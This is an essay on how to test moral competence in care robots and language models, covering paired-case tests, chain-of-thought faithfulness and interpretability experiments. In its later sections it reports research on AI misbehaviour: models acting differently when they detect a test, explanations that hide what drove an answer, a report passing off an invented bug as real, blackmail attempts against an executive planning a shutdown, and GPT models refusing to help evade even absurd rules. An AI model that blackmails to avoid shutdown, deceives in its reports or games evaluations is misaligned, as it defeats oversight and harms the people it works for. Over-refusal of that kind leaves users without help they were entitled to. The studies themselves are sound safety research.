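4. Moral decision making and action: choosing what to do in the light of the norms, and doing it. After the fall, the robot would have to call the nurse, not merely conclude that someone should.
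5. Moral communication: explaining one's own conduct and responding to other people's. The robot would have to tell the resident why it was going against her wishes, and answer her if she objected.

Malle thought that this list removed the need to decide whether a robot was "fully" a moral agent, and that designers could give a robot some of the elements but not others. Schmiljun (2019), in *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots*, objects to treating moral competence as a set of separate parts that designers can change or leave out. He relies on the psychologist Georg Lind, who distinguishes two aspects of moral behaviour. Moral orientation consists of the principles a person prefers, which may range from avoiding injury to oneself to upholding universal justice. Moral competence is the ability to apply such principles consistently while attending to differences between situations.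 Lind calls them aspects because neither occurs without the other, just as a musical note cannot have pitch without loudness. Schmiljun concludes that a moral robot needs both orientation and competence.

He is right that skill alone is not enough. A robot could notice every breach of a norm, reason carefully and explain itself well, and still hide falls because its highest principle was to protect the home from complaints. But Malle's system of norms already serves much of the purpose of an orientation, as Schmiljun partly acknowledges in comparing the two. Even if an agent needs both competence and orientation, it may still be possible to study competence separately, just as a musician can measure a note's pitch and ignore its loudness. Lind devised a Moral Competence Test with two dilemmas, a doctor's and a workers', each with twelve statements. According to *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral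 competence in health care-related ethical problems*, which applied the test to ChatGPT, Lind designed it to measure competence separately from opinions and beliefs.

Malle's list is a useful guide to what to test, but a robot can seem to have an element that it lacks. Robot A, for example, explains its refusal fluently, but its explanation has nothing to do with why it refused. Tests written for people can miss this because people rarely memorize the answers to a moral questionnaire, whereas a language model may have been trained on the questionnaire and decades of commentary on it.

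### Three obstacles to testing competence

Julia Haas and colleagues published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature* in February 2026, and co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, explained the proposal to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. The roadmap relies on the distinction between moral performance, which is giving the right answer, and moral competence, which is giving it for the right reasons. The difference matters to a hospital that wants a model to help allocate organs for transplant, because good answers to past cases are not very reassuring if nobody knows whether they depended on medical need or on some accident of phrasing. Haas and colleagues think that evidence of competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

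Their definition of competence doesn't mention feeling, so a modest internalist can accept it. A strict internalist will want more. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even speaking of moral competence in language models is controversial, and argues that current models don't have it if the term implies motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

Haas and colleagues identify three challenges, including the facsimile problem, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes as the danger that a model imitates moral reasoning without having stable commitments. They propose writing questions that no model has seen and that are hard to answer by guessing what people want to hear. For example, a resident might tell the robot that she fell off a cliff in a dream and ask it not to tell the nurse. A robot that has learned only what people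 usually say about falls will warn her of hidden injuries.

Another challenge is moral multidimensionality, meaning that many considerations bear on a moral question and whether one matters can depend on the others. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. The roadmap therefore recommends questions with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not, so that testers can see which changes affect the answer. Testers should also vary the wording and format, because researchers have found that models can give opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it is multiple choice or asks for a brief reply. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* likewise calls the behaviour of models in moral decisions "brittle and inconsistent".

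The remaining challenge is pluralism, the variation of moral norms between cultures and areas of life. According to UAB Reporter, no clever test can solve this, and the roadmap suggests a global effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures. Pluralism also complicates the tests with replaceable parts, because somebody has to decide which parts are relevant. If the only nurse on duty is a man, many residents will think his sex is irrelevant to whether the robot should call him. A resident whose religion restricts who may examine her will disagree, and the robot would not be wrong to take her view into account.

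### What earlier tests measured

Few existing tests meet these standards. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. They classified each paper by its datasets (the problems researchers give the models), the behaviours it evaluates, and its scoring metrics.

Nearly all the datasets are fixed lists of cases, which may have been in later models' training data. Over half of the papers use artificial dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley, and only 14 use cases that researchers found in real life. Snoswell and colleagues' main objection is that whoever writes a test case has already picked out the facts that matter. The writer leaves out irrelevant details, such as the weather, and often describes what remains with words such as "steal" or "lie". They estimate that this does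 99% of the work for the model. They found only one possible exception, a study that required models to pick out what mattered as they played text-based games. A care robot has to pick out the important facts itself. On an ordinary morning, it might need to notice that a resident who always finishes her breakfast has not touched it.

All but one of the papers evaluate the model's verdicts. Only 23 evaluate how well it weighs the relevant features of a case, and only three evaluate whether it can tell that it needs more information. Thirteen examine whether users can steer a model towards a different moral outlook.

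Fifty-two papers score a model by comparing its verdicts with a reference standard, such as the majority view of paid online workers. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most hard moral questions, and that adding up their votes can produce contradictory verdicts. They would rather test whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable.

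This is a better standard than agreement with a majority, and it allows for pluralism. But a reasonable justification may still have nothing to do with the decision. A hiring committee that chooses the director's nephew because of the family connection can still write an excellent report on his qualifications afterwards. For a modest internalist, the survey's most important finding is therefore that 33 papers asked models for justifications and 27 assessed the quality of the models' reasoning, but none investigated whether the justifications grounded the verdicts.

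### Noticing what matters

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to fill two of the gaps that the survey describes, by testing whether models notice what matters in an untidy case and whether they notice what they haven't been told. They gave six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five tasks for each case:

1. Identify the morally relevant features.
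2. Give each feature a weight, so that the weights add up to 100.
3. Say why each feature matters.
4. Combine these reasons into an overall judgement.
5. Name any further information that could affect the judgement.

One experiment used twelve short stories from published tests. The researchers recruited 22 members of the public and picked the best human response to each story. Then 590 other people compared responses in pairs, without knowing which came from a machine, and chose the better one on each task. The other experiment used twelve new cases, with relevant facts scattered among irrelevant ones and morally loaded words removed. The researchers added responses from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new judges.

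Kilov and colleagues analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a score β and estimates the probability that competitor *i* will beat competitor *j* as

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ*))

Scores are relative to the public's, which is set at 0. On the published stories, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. Four of the six models did significantly better than the public on this task, and four did so at naming missing information. No model did significantly worse on any task.

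On the new cases, three models did significantly worse than the public at identifying relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which means it went from winning about 53% of comparisons with the human response to winning about 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse at weighting the features. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Only Gemini 1.5 Flash did better at naming missing information. The researchers were surprised that the philosophers did no better than the public on any task.

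The researchers conclude that packaged cases make models look more competent than they are. That is plausible, but the two experiments differed in more than packaging. The new cases could not have been in the models' training data, different members of the public answered them, and most of the judges now lived in Britain instead of North America. The models were scored relative to the public, so better human answers would also have lowered the models' scores. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because the researchers had used it to rewrite the new cases. The scores also still come from human judges, and style can sway their ratings.

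The fifth task is also easier than the skill it is meant to test, because the model is told to look for missing information. When a resident says she is unhurt, a robot has to recognize without prompting that it should ask whether she hit her head.

Kilov and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026, when its six models were already old. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a 2026 essay by Seth Lazar, a co-author of the study, describes a larger successor. Lazar's laboratory generated more than 4,000 cases and kept 1,000. Models identified the relevant features of each case, first in a clean version and then with distractions such as irrelevant detail or a surrounding chat transcript. They picked out much the same features both times, except for a very small model that failed to do so when distractions were added. Lazar says the problem "basically seems solved"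 on this test but allows that the test may be too easy to reveal the remaining differences.

This result supersedes the earlier one as a description of current models, though the two studies tested slightly different things. A model that fails to account for the same important fact in both versions will look perfectly steady. Neither study shows that the features a model lists are the ones that determine its verdict. The hiring committee could also list the nephew's qualifications, with sensible weights adding up to 100, even if those qualifications didn't determine its choice.

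### Two hundred pairs of cases

One way to test whether a machine responds to moral reasons is to change a fact in a case and see whether its verdict changes. Suppose a tester writes 200 pairs of short cases about residents' requests. In 100 pairs, the two cases differ in a fact that ought to reverse the verdict. For example, a resident asks the robot to keep quiet about a fall in one case and about a spilt cup of tea in the other. In the other 100 pairs, the cases differ in a fact that ought not to matter, such as whether the resident fell on a green carpet or a blue one. The tester gives all the cases to robots A and B and counts how often each robot's verdict changes within a pair.

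| | Relevant fact changes (100 pairs) | Irrelevant fact changes (100 pairs) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| Robot B | 90 | 5 | 85 |

Both columns are necessary because a robot that changed its verdict whenever anything changed would score 100 in the first, and one that never changed its verdict would score a perfect 0 in the second. Lazar calls a model robust if it gives the same answer after a morally irrelevant change, and coherent if its answers make sense together when the cases differ in a relevant way.

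Robot A has neither virtue. With 100 pairs of each kind, the standard error of the difference between its two rates is about 7 percentage points, so chance could easily produce the 4-point difference. A table of replies that matches requests by their wording could easily behave like this, because any new word, whether "tea" or "blue", may lead to a different entry. Robot B changes its verdict 18 times as often when the changed fact matters as when it does not. The difference between its two rates is 85 points, with a standard error of about 4, so chance cannot plausibly explain it.

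A tester who saw only one case from each pair might have missed this, because robot A could have answered each of those cases acceptably. The pairs are better evidence because they test whether the robot would have decided differently if the reasons had been different, which is part of what Semler means by responsiveness to reasons.

Some real models fail a test of this general kind. Lazar's laboratory asked models to help people get round rules, some of them justified and others unjust, illegitimate or absurd. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition, while xAI's Grok would help with almost anything. Claude and Gemini were better at telling good rules from bad ones, though they too were overly inclined to enforce bad rules. Whether a rule deserves obedience plainly matters to whether one should help someone evade it, yet it hardly affected the GPT models'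 decisions. Lazar attributes this to their training, not to a lack of ability. If he is right, a model may be able to recognise a moral reason and still not act on it.

The laboratory has also tested whether models respond to the strength of a reason. It wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, increasing one desirable or undesirable feature a step at a time, and had models choose between each version and other statements. For example, a model that prefers curing patients should choose a statement more often as the number of patients cured goes up. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this measure of coherence, compared with 10% for a model without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lazar does not claim that these choices predict what models do in practice, but they suggest that a model can reverse its verdict in clear cases, as robot B does,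 and still weigh reasons inconsistently in closer ones.

### What robot B's score leaves open

Robot B's verdicts might depend on something that usually accompanies the relevant fact rather than on the fact itself. If every case that called for a report contained the word "fall", a robot that responded only to that word would do very well. The tester can check for this by describing a fall without the word ("she was on the floor when I came in") and by using the word where nobody is hurt, as in the request about the dream. The verdict also has to change in the right direction. A robot that reported the spilt tea and hid the fall would change its verdict within the pair, but it would be treating the fall as a reason not to report.

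The average may also hide a pattern. Robot B failed to change its verdict in ten of the pairs where it should have. If those ten have nothing in common, the robot is a little unreliable. But if all ten concern missed medicine, the robot doesn't recognize one kind of danger, and relying on its score of 90 would be a serious mistake for a home.

A robot may also do well because it was prepared with similar cases. Suppose that 80 of the 100 relevant pairs closely resemble cases robot B's makers used in preparing it, and that it changed its verdict in all 80. Since it changed its verdict in 90 pairs overall, it did so in only ten of the 20 unfamiliar ones. Its success rate on the cases that best test its competence is therefore 50%, not 90%. The tester needs to know whether the robot can apply what it learned to a case that looks different but raises the same consideration, and so should write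 new pairs after the robot is finished and report the results for them separately. Familiarity is not a fault in itself, since nurses also learn from cases like the ones they will meet.

A robot may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only while the test lasted. Lazar mentions a similar problem, called evaluation awareness, as an obstacle to testing models with more extreme cases of unjust rules. Comparing the two cases in a pair does not help, because a robot that recognises one as a test will probably recognise the other. The home could instead slip the cases into the robot's ordinary work, weeks apart, and compare its answers with what it does when a resident really falls. But real events rarely come in pairs that differ in a single fact, so a more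 realistic test makes it harder to tell which fact changed the robot's behaviour.

The pairs also show what the verdict depends on, but they don't show that the robot's own explanation is true. Robot B might say that it reports falls because of the danger to the resident, when its verdict depends on whether the home could be sued. The danger and the risk of a lawsuit usually occur together, but a tester can separate them by asking the robot for its reason first and then changing only the fact it named. If the robot still insists on telling the nurse when the danger is gone but the risk of a lawsuit remains, its explanation was wrong. Snoswell and colleagues found this kind of check in none of the 69 papers.

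A robot that passed all these checks could in principle still be working from a table, since Block's programmers could write entries for both cases in every pair. In practice they would have to anticipate cases the tester had not yet invented, so success on many new pairs makes a table very unlikely. If robot C did as well as robot B on such pairs, a modest internalist would have good reason to think that something inside robot C tracks the resident's safety and privacy, but would not know what that something was.

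## Evidence from a machine's internal workings

A robot's design affects how hard it is to find out what inside it produces its verdicts. If a robot follows written rules, as B does, engineers can read them. A language model can write out its reasoning in ordinary sentences, but these may not describe what led to its answer. The numbers it computes along the way do lead to the answer, but someone has to interpret them before a reader can understand them.

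### A decision record that people can read

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a rule-based system called a consequence engine, which predicts the results of a robot's possible actions and uses them to judge the actions ethically. Its developers verified it formally, using software to check its behaviour in every situation their model of the world allowed. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes that such robots also carry an "ethical black box", which would record the internal states of the component that does the ethical reasoning so that investigators could find out why a robot made a wrong decision. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for the device, which works like an aircraft's flight recorder and stores what the robot sensed, how it moved and what it decided.

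Suppose robot B has a recorder like this, and gives each option a cost by the following rule:

cost = 10 × risk of untreated injury + loss of privacy

The record for the night of the fall lists a risk of 0.30 and a privacy loss of 0 if the robot stays silent, and a risk of 0.02 and a privacy loss of 1 if it tells the nurse. The total penalty is therefore 3.0 for silence and 1.2 for telling, so the robot tells the nurse. An investigator can work out that the robot would have stayed silent if the risk of silence had been below 0.12.

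If the recorder stores the figures the program actually used, the record shows which considerations produced the refusal and how much each counted. If robot B had hidden a serious fall, the record could also help locate the mistake by showing whether the robot's sensors missed the fall, its prediction underestimated the danger, or its rule gave privacy too much weight. Questioning a nurse could not distinguish these causes as clearly.

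The record does not establish that the variable named "risk" measures risk. If engineers renamed it "x17", the robot would make exactly the same decisions. The variable measures risk only if it goes up when a resident hits her head and down when she lands on a cushion, and an investigator has to check this against real falls. The same caution applies to psychological names. To verify the consequence engine in a more general scenario, its developers had to give it "mental states", because their software was meant for programs built from beliefs, desires and intentions. These states made the proof possible, but they are not evidence that the robot believed anything in the sense Johnson requires.

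### Whether written reasoning drives the answer

If robot C is a language model, it may write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call it faithful if the steps it describes are the ones that produced the answer. Unlike robot B's record, which comes directly from the calculation that made its decision, a chain of thought is more text from a system that learned to write by imitating people, so its faithfulness needs testing.

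A tester can check a robot's stated reasons by planting a hint. For example, the tester could give robot C a case in which it would normally report a fall, and add that the manager thinks the resident is exaggerating. If the robot then doesn't report the fall, the remark changed its decision. If the reasons it gives include only the resident's privacy, they leave out something that changed its decision.

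Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran this kind of test on questions from a standard multiple-choice exam. When a cue in the prompt had influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described that influence in 59% of cases, while a DeepSeek model without that training did so in only 7%. Training a model to reason seems to make its explanations more faithful, but R1 still often left out the cue.

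Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Failing to acknowledge a helpful hint is not serious if the model would have solved the puzzle without it. But if the model needed the hint, a reader will credit it with working out something it was told.

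*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models can also give unfaithful explanations when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer yes both when asked whether the nurse was more to blame than the manager and when asked whether the manager was more to blame than the nurse. Models that reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

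A more direct test is to alter the reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. An engineer could change robot C's sentence "a fall can cause hidden injuries" to "a fall this small cannot cause an injury". If the robot still called the nurse, its decision probably did not depend on that sentence, unless it had noticed the mistake or had another sufficient reason to call.

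The figures for R1, a model released in January 2025, come from exam questions and puzzles, so they don't show how faithfully current models explain their answers to moral questions. Moral explanations may well be less faithful than others if developers reward models for sounding considerate.

### Reading a concept and changing it

At each stage of its processing, or layer, a language model represents what it has read as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, a linear probe, to tell from these numbers whether, say, a sentence has moral content. The probe multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

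score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

A score above zero means "moral" and one below zero means "neutral". The weights also define a direction, and activations further along it get higher scores.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a probe for each of the six categories in a version of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The training data for each category was 32 pairs of otherwise similar sentences, one moral and one neutral. The six resulting directions were distinct but related. Their average similarity was 0.26, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts. The models therefore seem to represent something the moral categories share, though Reblitz-Richardson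 has not ruled out that this is emotional charge rather than morality.

A probe may also learn the wording of its examples. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, trained one to tell whether a moral question asked about a rule or about consequences. It classified all 240 questions in one test correctly, but only 19 of 32 questions with new wording. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. Matching keywords from a simple list classified 24 correctly.

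Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present in the network, not that the model uses it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares unused information to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Claude answered "soccer", they found the pattern for that word in its activations, but this showed only a correlation. They then replaced the pattern with an equally strong one for "rugby", and Claude answered "rugby". Unlike changing a scoreboard, changing the pattern changed the outcome, so the pattern must have helped to produce the answer.

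The simplest intervention of this kind is

h′ = h + αv

where *h* is the activation, *v* is a direction linked to some concept, and *α* sets how strongly the researcher pushes along it. A negative *α* pushes the other way. Everything else in the input stays the same, so if the answer changes, the push caused the change.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 models and five moral foundations. To find the direction for care, for instance, they averaged a model's activations over about 200 short scenarios in which someone causes harm, then subtracted the average for scenarios in which someone merely breaks a convention. They then shifted the model's activations along this direction while it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose roughly linearly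 with the size of the shift.

This is good evidence that the directions can affect moral answers, but 68 out of 70 may overstate how regular the effect is. The researchers chose the layer for each model by how well it responded to the push, so a layer chosen in advance might have done worse. Agreeing with statements about kindness also doesn't show that a model would notice that a resident is frightened. The effect extended somewhat beyond the questionnaire. Pushing models from authority towards care changed their answers on a separate test of values in the predicted direction in 76% of cases, but it worked for only four of the 14 models on a question about politics.

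As a control, Shi compared pushing a model along the direction for rules and consequences with pushing it equally hard along a random direction. The first changed the model's judgements about 2.3 times as much as the second. Part of the effect therefore comes from disturbing the network, and researchers who omit this comparison could mistake the disturbance for moral influence.

Something that can change an answer may not be what normally produces it. Sedatives make people fall asleep, for example, but people usually fall asleep without them. When Shi removed the direction from the network instead of adding to it, the model's judgements showed almost no specific change. Shi therefore claims only that models are sensitive to how someone frames a moral question, not that they have internalised a way of moral reasoning.

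A modest internalist would do best to intervene on how the model responds to a reason. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) takes a step toward this. It changes one feature of a dilemma, for example by turning unknown hostages into the reader's family, and then uses interventions to control how much such changes affect the model. This combines the paired-case test with a test of the model's internal workings.

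### Taking a concept away

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) got clearer results by removing a concept in the research behind the soccer experiment, reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, their method, the Jacobian lens, finds the direction that makes the model more likely to say that word at some point, on average over a thousand texts. Researchers can use the lens to list the words a model is disposed to say but has not said, and then add or remove them.

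In one experiment, the researchers stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks and asked it to reflect, for instance on the most honest thing it could do. They trained it to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles for its models. Then they tested it without asking it to reflect. The model had to report on work in which an agent had looked for a software bug, failed to find one and made one up. An automated grader scored the reports from 0, for openly admitting this, to 1, for presenting the invented bug as real. The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07.

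The lens showed that words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active inside the trained model. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection, the trained model's score went back up to 0.22, which undid about five-sixths of the improvement. The same removal left the original model at 0.25, so it does not make every model less honest. This is strong evidence that the trained model's honesty depended on these representations.

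A second test, which gave the model professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive, had less clear results. Training lowered the model's score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing ethics-related directions raised the trained model's score to 0.23, but it also raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the effect was not specific to what the training had added.

A modest internalist should take the first result seriously, because something connected with honesty caused honest behaviour. But it may have worked only as a reminder, without any grasp of why the invented bug mattered to the person reading the report. To tell the difference, researchers would need to test whether the same representations also respond correctly when openness is inappropriate, such as when a visitor asks about a resident's medical secrets.

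Researchers can also use the lens to test a model's stated reasons for refusing to do wrong. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model identified the test in only 3% of trials and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180.

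Recognising the test was therefore one cause of the model's good behaviour, but not the only one, since the model still refused in the other 167 trials. In most of these, it reasoned that blackmail was wrong whatever its own situation. That reasoning may explain the refusals, but this experiment did not test whether it does. Researchers could test it by removing the model's internal representation of the harm to the executive and seeing whether the refusals stop.

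### Access to information and experience

Gurnee and colleagues built the lens to investigate consciousness. According to global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that mostly work separately and without awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared "workspace" that many of these processes can read. A person can then report it, keep it in mind and reason with it, which is called access consciousness. The researchers looked for something that plays the same role in language models.

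They found several of the expected signs. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changes its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step, a similar replacement changed the answer to match 70% of the time.

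Another experiment separated the workspace from the model's more automatic processing. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations the lens picks out. The model said French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do so. Information about the language was evidently available elsewhere in the network, and only some tasks relied on the workspace. The workspace is also small, as one would expect from the theory. It typically holds about 25 active word directions at once and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

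These results matter to Semler's account because she accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness. If the results hold up, a critic can no longer simply assume that language models lack it. However, Gurnee and colleagues note that the resemblance to the brain is incomplete, because the model has no clearly separate specialised processes competing for entry to the workspace, and information passes forward through its layers instead of circulating. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory, say in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions.

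A strict internalist wants to know whether the model is phenomenally conscious, and an argument from the workspace to that conclusion needs two premises:

1. The model has a global workspace.
2. Anything with a global workspace has experiences.

The experiments support only the first premise. Someone could accept every result and still reject the second premise, because describing how information moves around a system doesn't explain why the system would feel anything. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on this, and Anthropic says the findings don't show whether Claude feels anything.

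Further experiments of the same kind can therefore strengthen the argument only up to a point. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the second premise is true and, if it is, a 50% chance that the model has a workspace of the right sort. The argument then supports a 15% probability that the model has experiences. If new experiments made the first premise certain, the figure would rise to 30%, and raising it further would require better evidence for the theory.

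The model's own reports do not fill this gap. When the researchers suppressed the most active contents of the workspace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently about itself, but its descriptions became flat and mechanical. The same thing happened when it described how another person felt while waiting for bad news, so the change does not show that the model had been reporting its own experiences and had lost access to them. The workspace seems to support writing about anyone's experience, and a novelist can write well about grief without feeling any at the time.

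### Who decides that a representation is moral?

All this evidence relies on labels that come from people or from models people trained. Reblitz-Richardson used a language model to write the moral and neutral sentences, starting from handwritten examples. Yu and colleagues used a language model to add to a set of scenarios that psychologists had written. To check the new scenarios, they had 39 people rate how wrong the acts were, and the ratings were about the same as those for the originals.

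Labelling is harder when researchers start from the network instead of the scenarios. Yu and colleagues also broke the activations down into finer patterns, called features, and had a language model describe the texts that activated each one most strongly. Annotators who knew Moral Foundations Theory then checked the descriptions and corrected about 8% of them. Some of the checked labels are still doubtful. One feature listed under "authority" responds to job titles containing the word "assistant", such as "assistant professor", which have no clear connection to the moral claims of authority.

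The internalist's evidence does not become anthropocentric, in Coeckelbergh's sense, just because annotators label the robot's activations. On the anthropocentric account, people's experience of the robot is the standard for ascribing agency. An annotator's label is a claim about what a pattern does, and it can be wrong even if every annotator agrees with it. If a direction in robot C represents danger to the resident, then suppressing it should make the robot less likely to report a fall, even when the tester describes the fall in new words, but should make little difference to whether the robot keeps a harmless secret. If these predictions fail, the label is mistaken.

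However, experiments on the network cannot resolve every kind of disagreement about labels. Moral Foundations Theory counts purity as a moral concern, while a rival theory that Yu and colleagues mention explains moral judgements in terms of harm. Suppose a model represents purity clearly and this representation affects its decisions. Whether the model is responding to a moral reason depends on whether purity matters morally, and measuring its activations cannot settle that. People have to make an ethical judgement about what matters in the case, as they do when they decide whether a nurse acted for a good reason, but this is different from judging the robot by how it appears to them.

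A stronger objection is that these methods rely on human concepts. A probe can find only categories that researchers thought to label, and the basic Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary. A machine might weigh a morally important consideration that nobody has a word for, and both methods could miss it.

Failure to find a human category is therefore weak evidence that a machine lacks moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson looked for the division that Moral Foundations Theory predicts between concerns that protect individuals and concerns that hold groups together, and found no evidence of it. But there are only ten ways to divide six categories into two groups of three, so even a perfect match with the theory would occur by chance one time in ten. If an engineer searches robot C for "care" and finds nothing, the robot may lack the concept,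 or she may have looked for it in the wrong form. She learns much more if she finds it and removing it is the only reason the robot stops calling the nurse.
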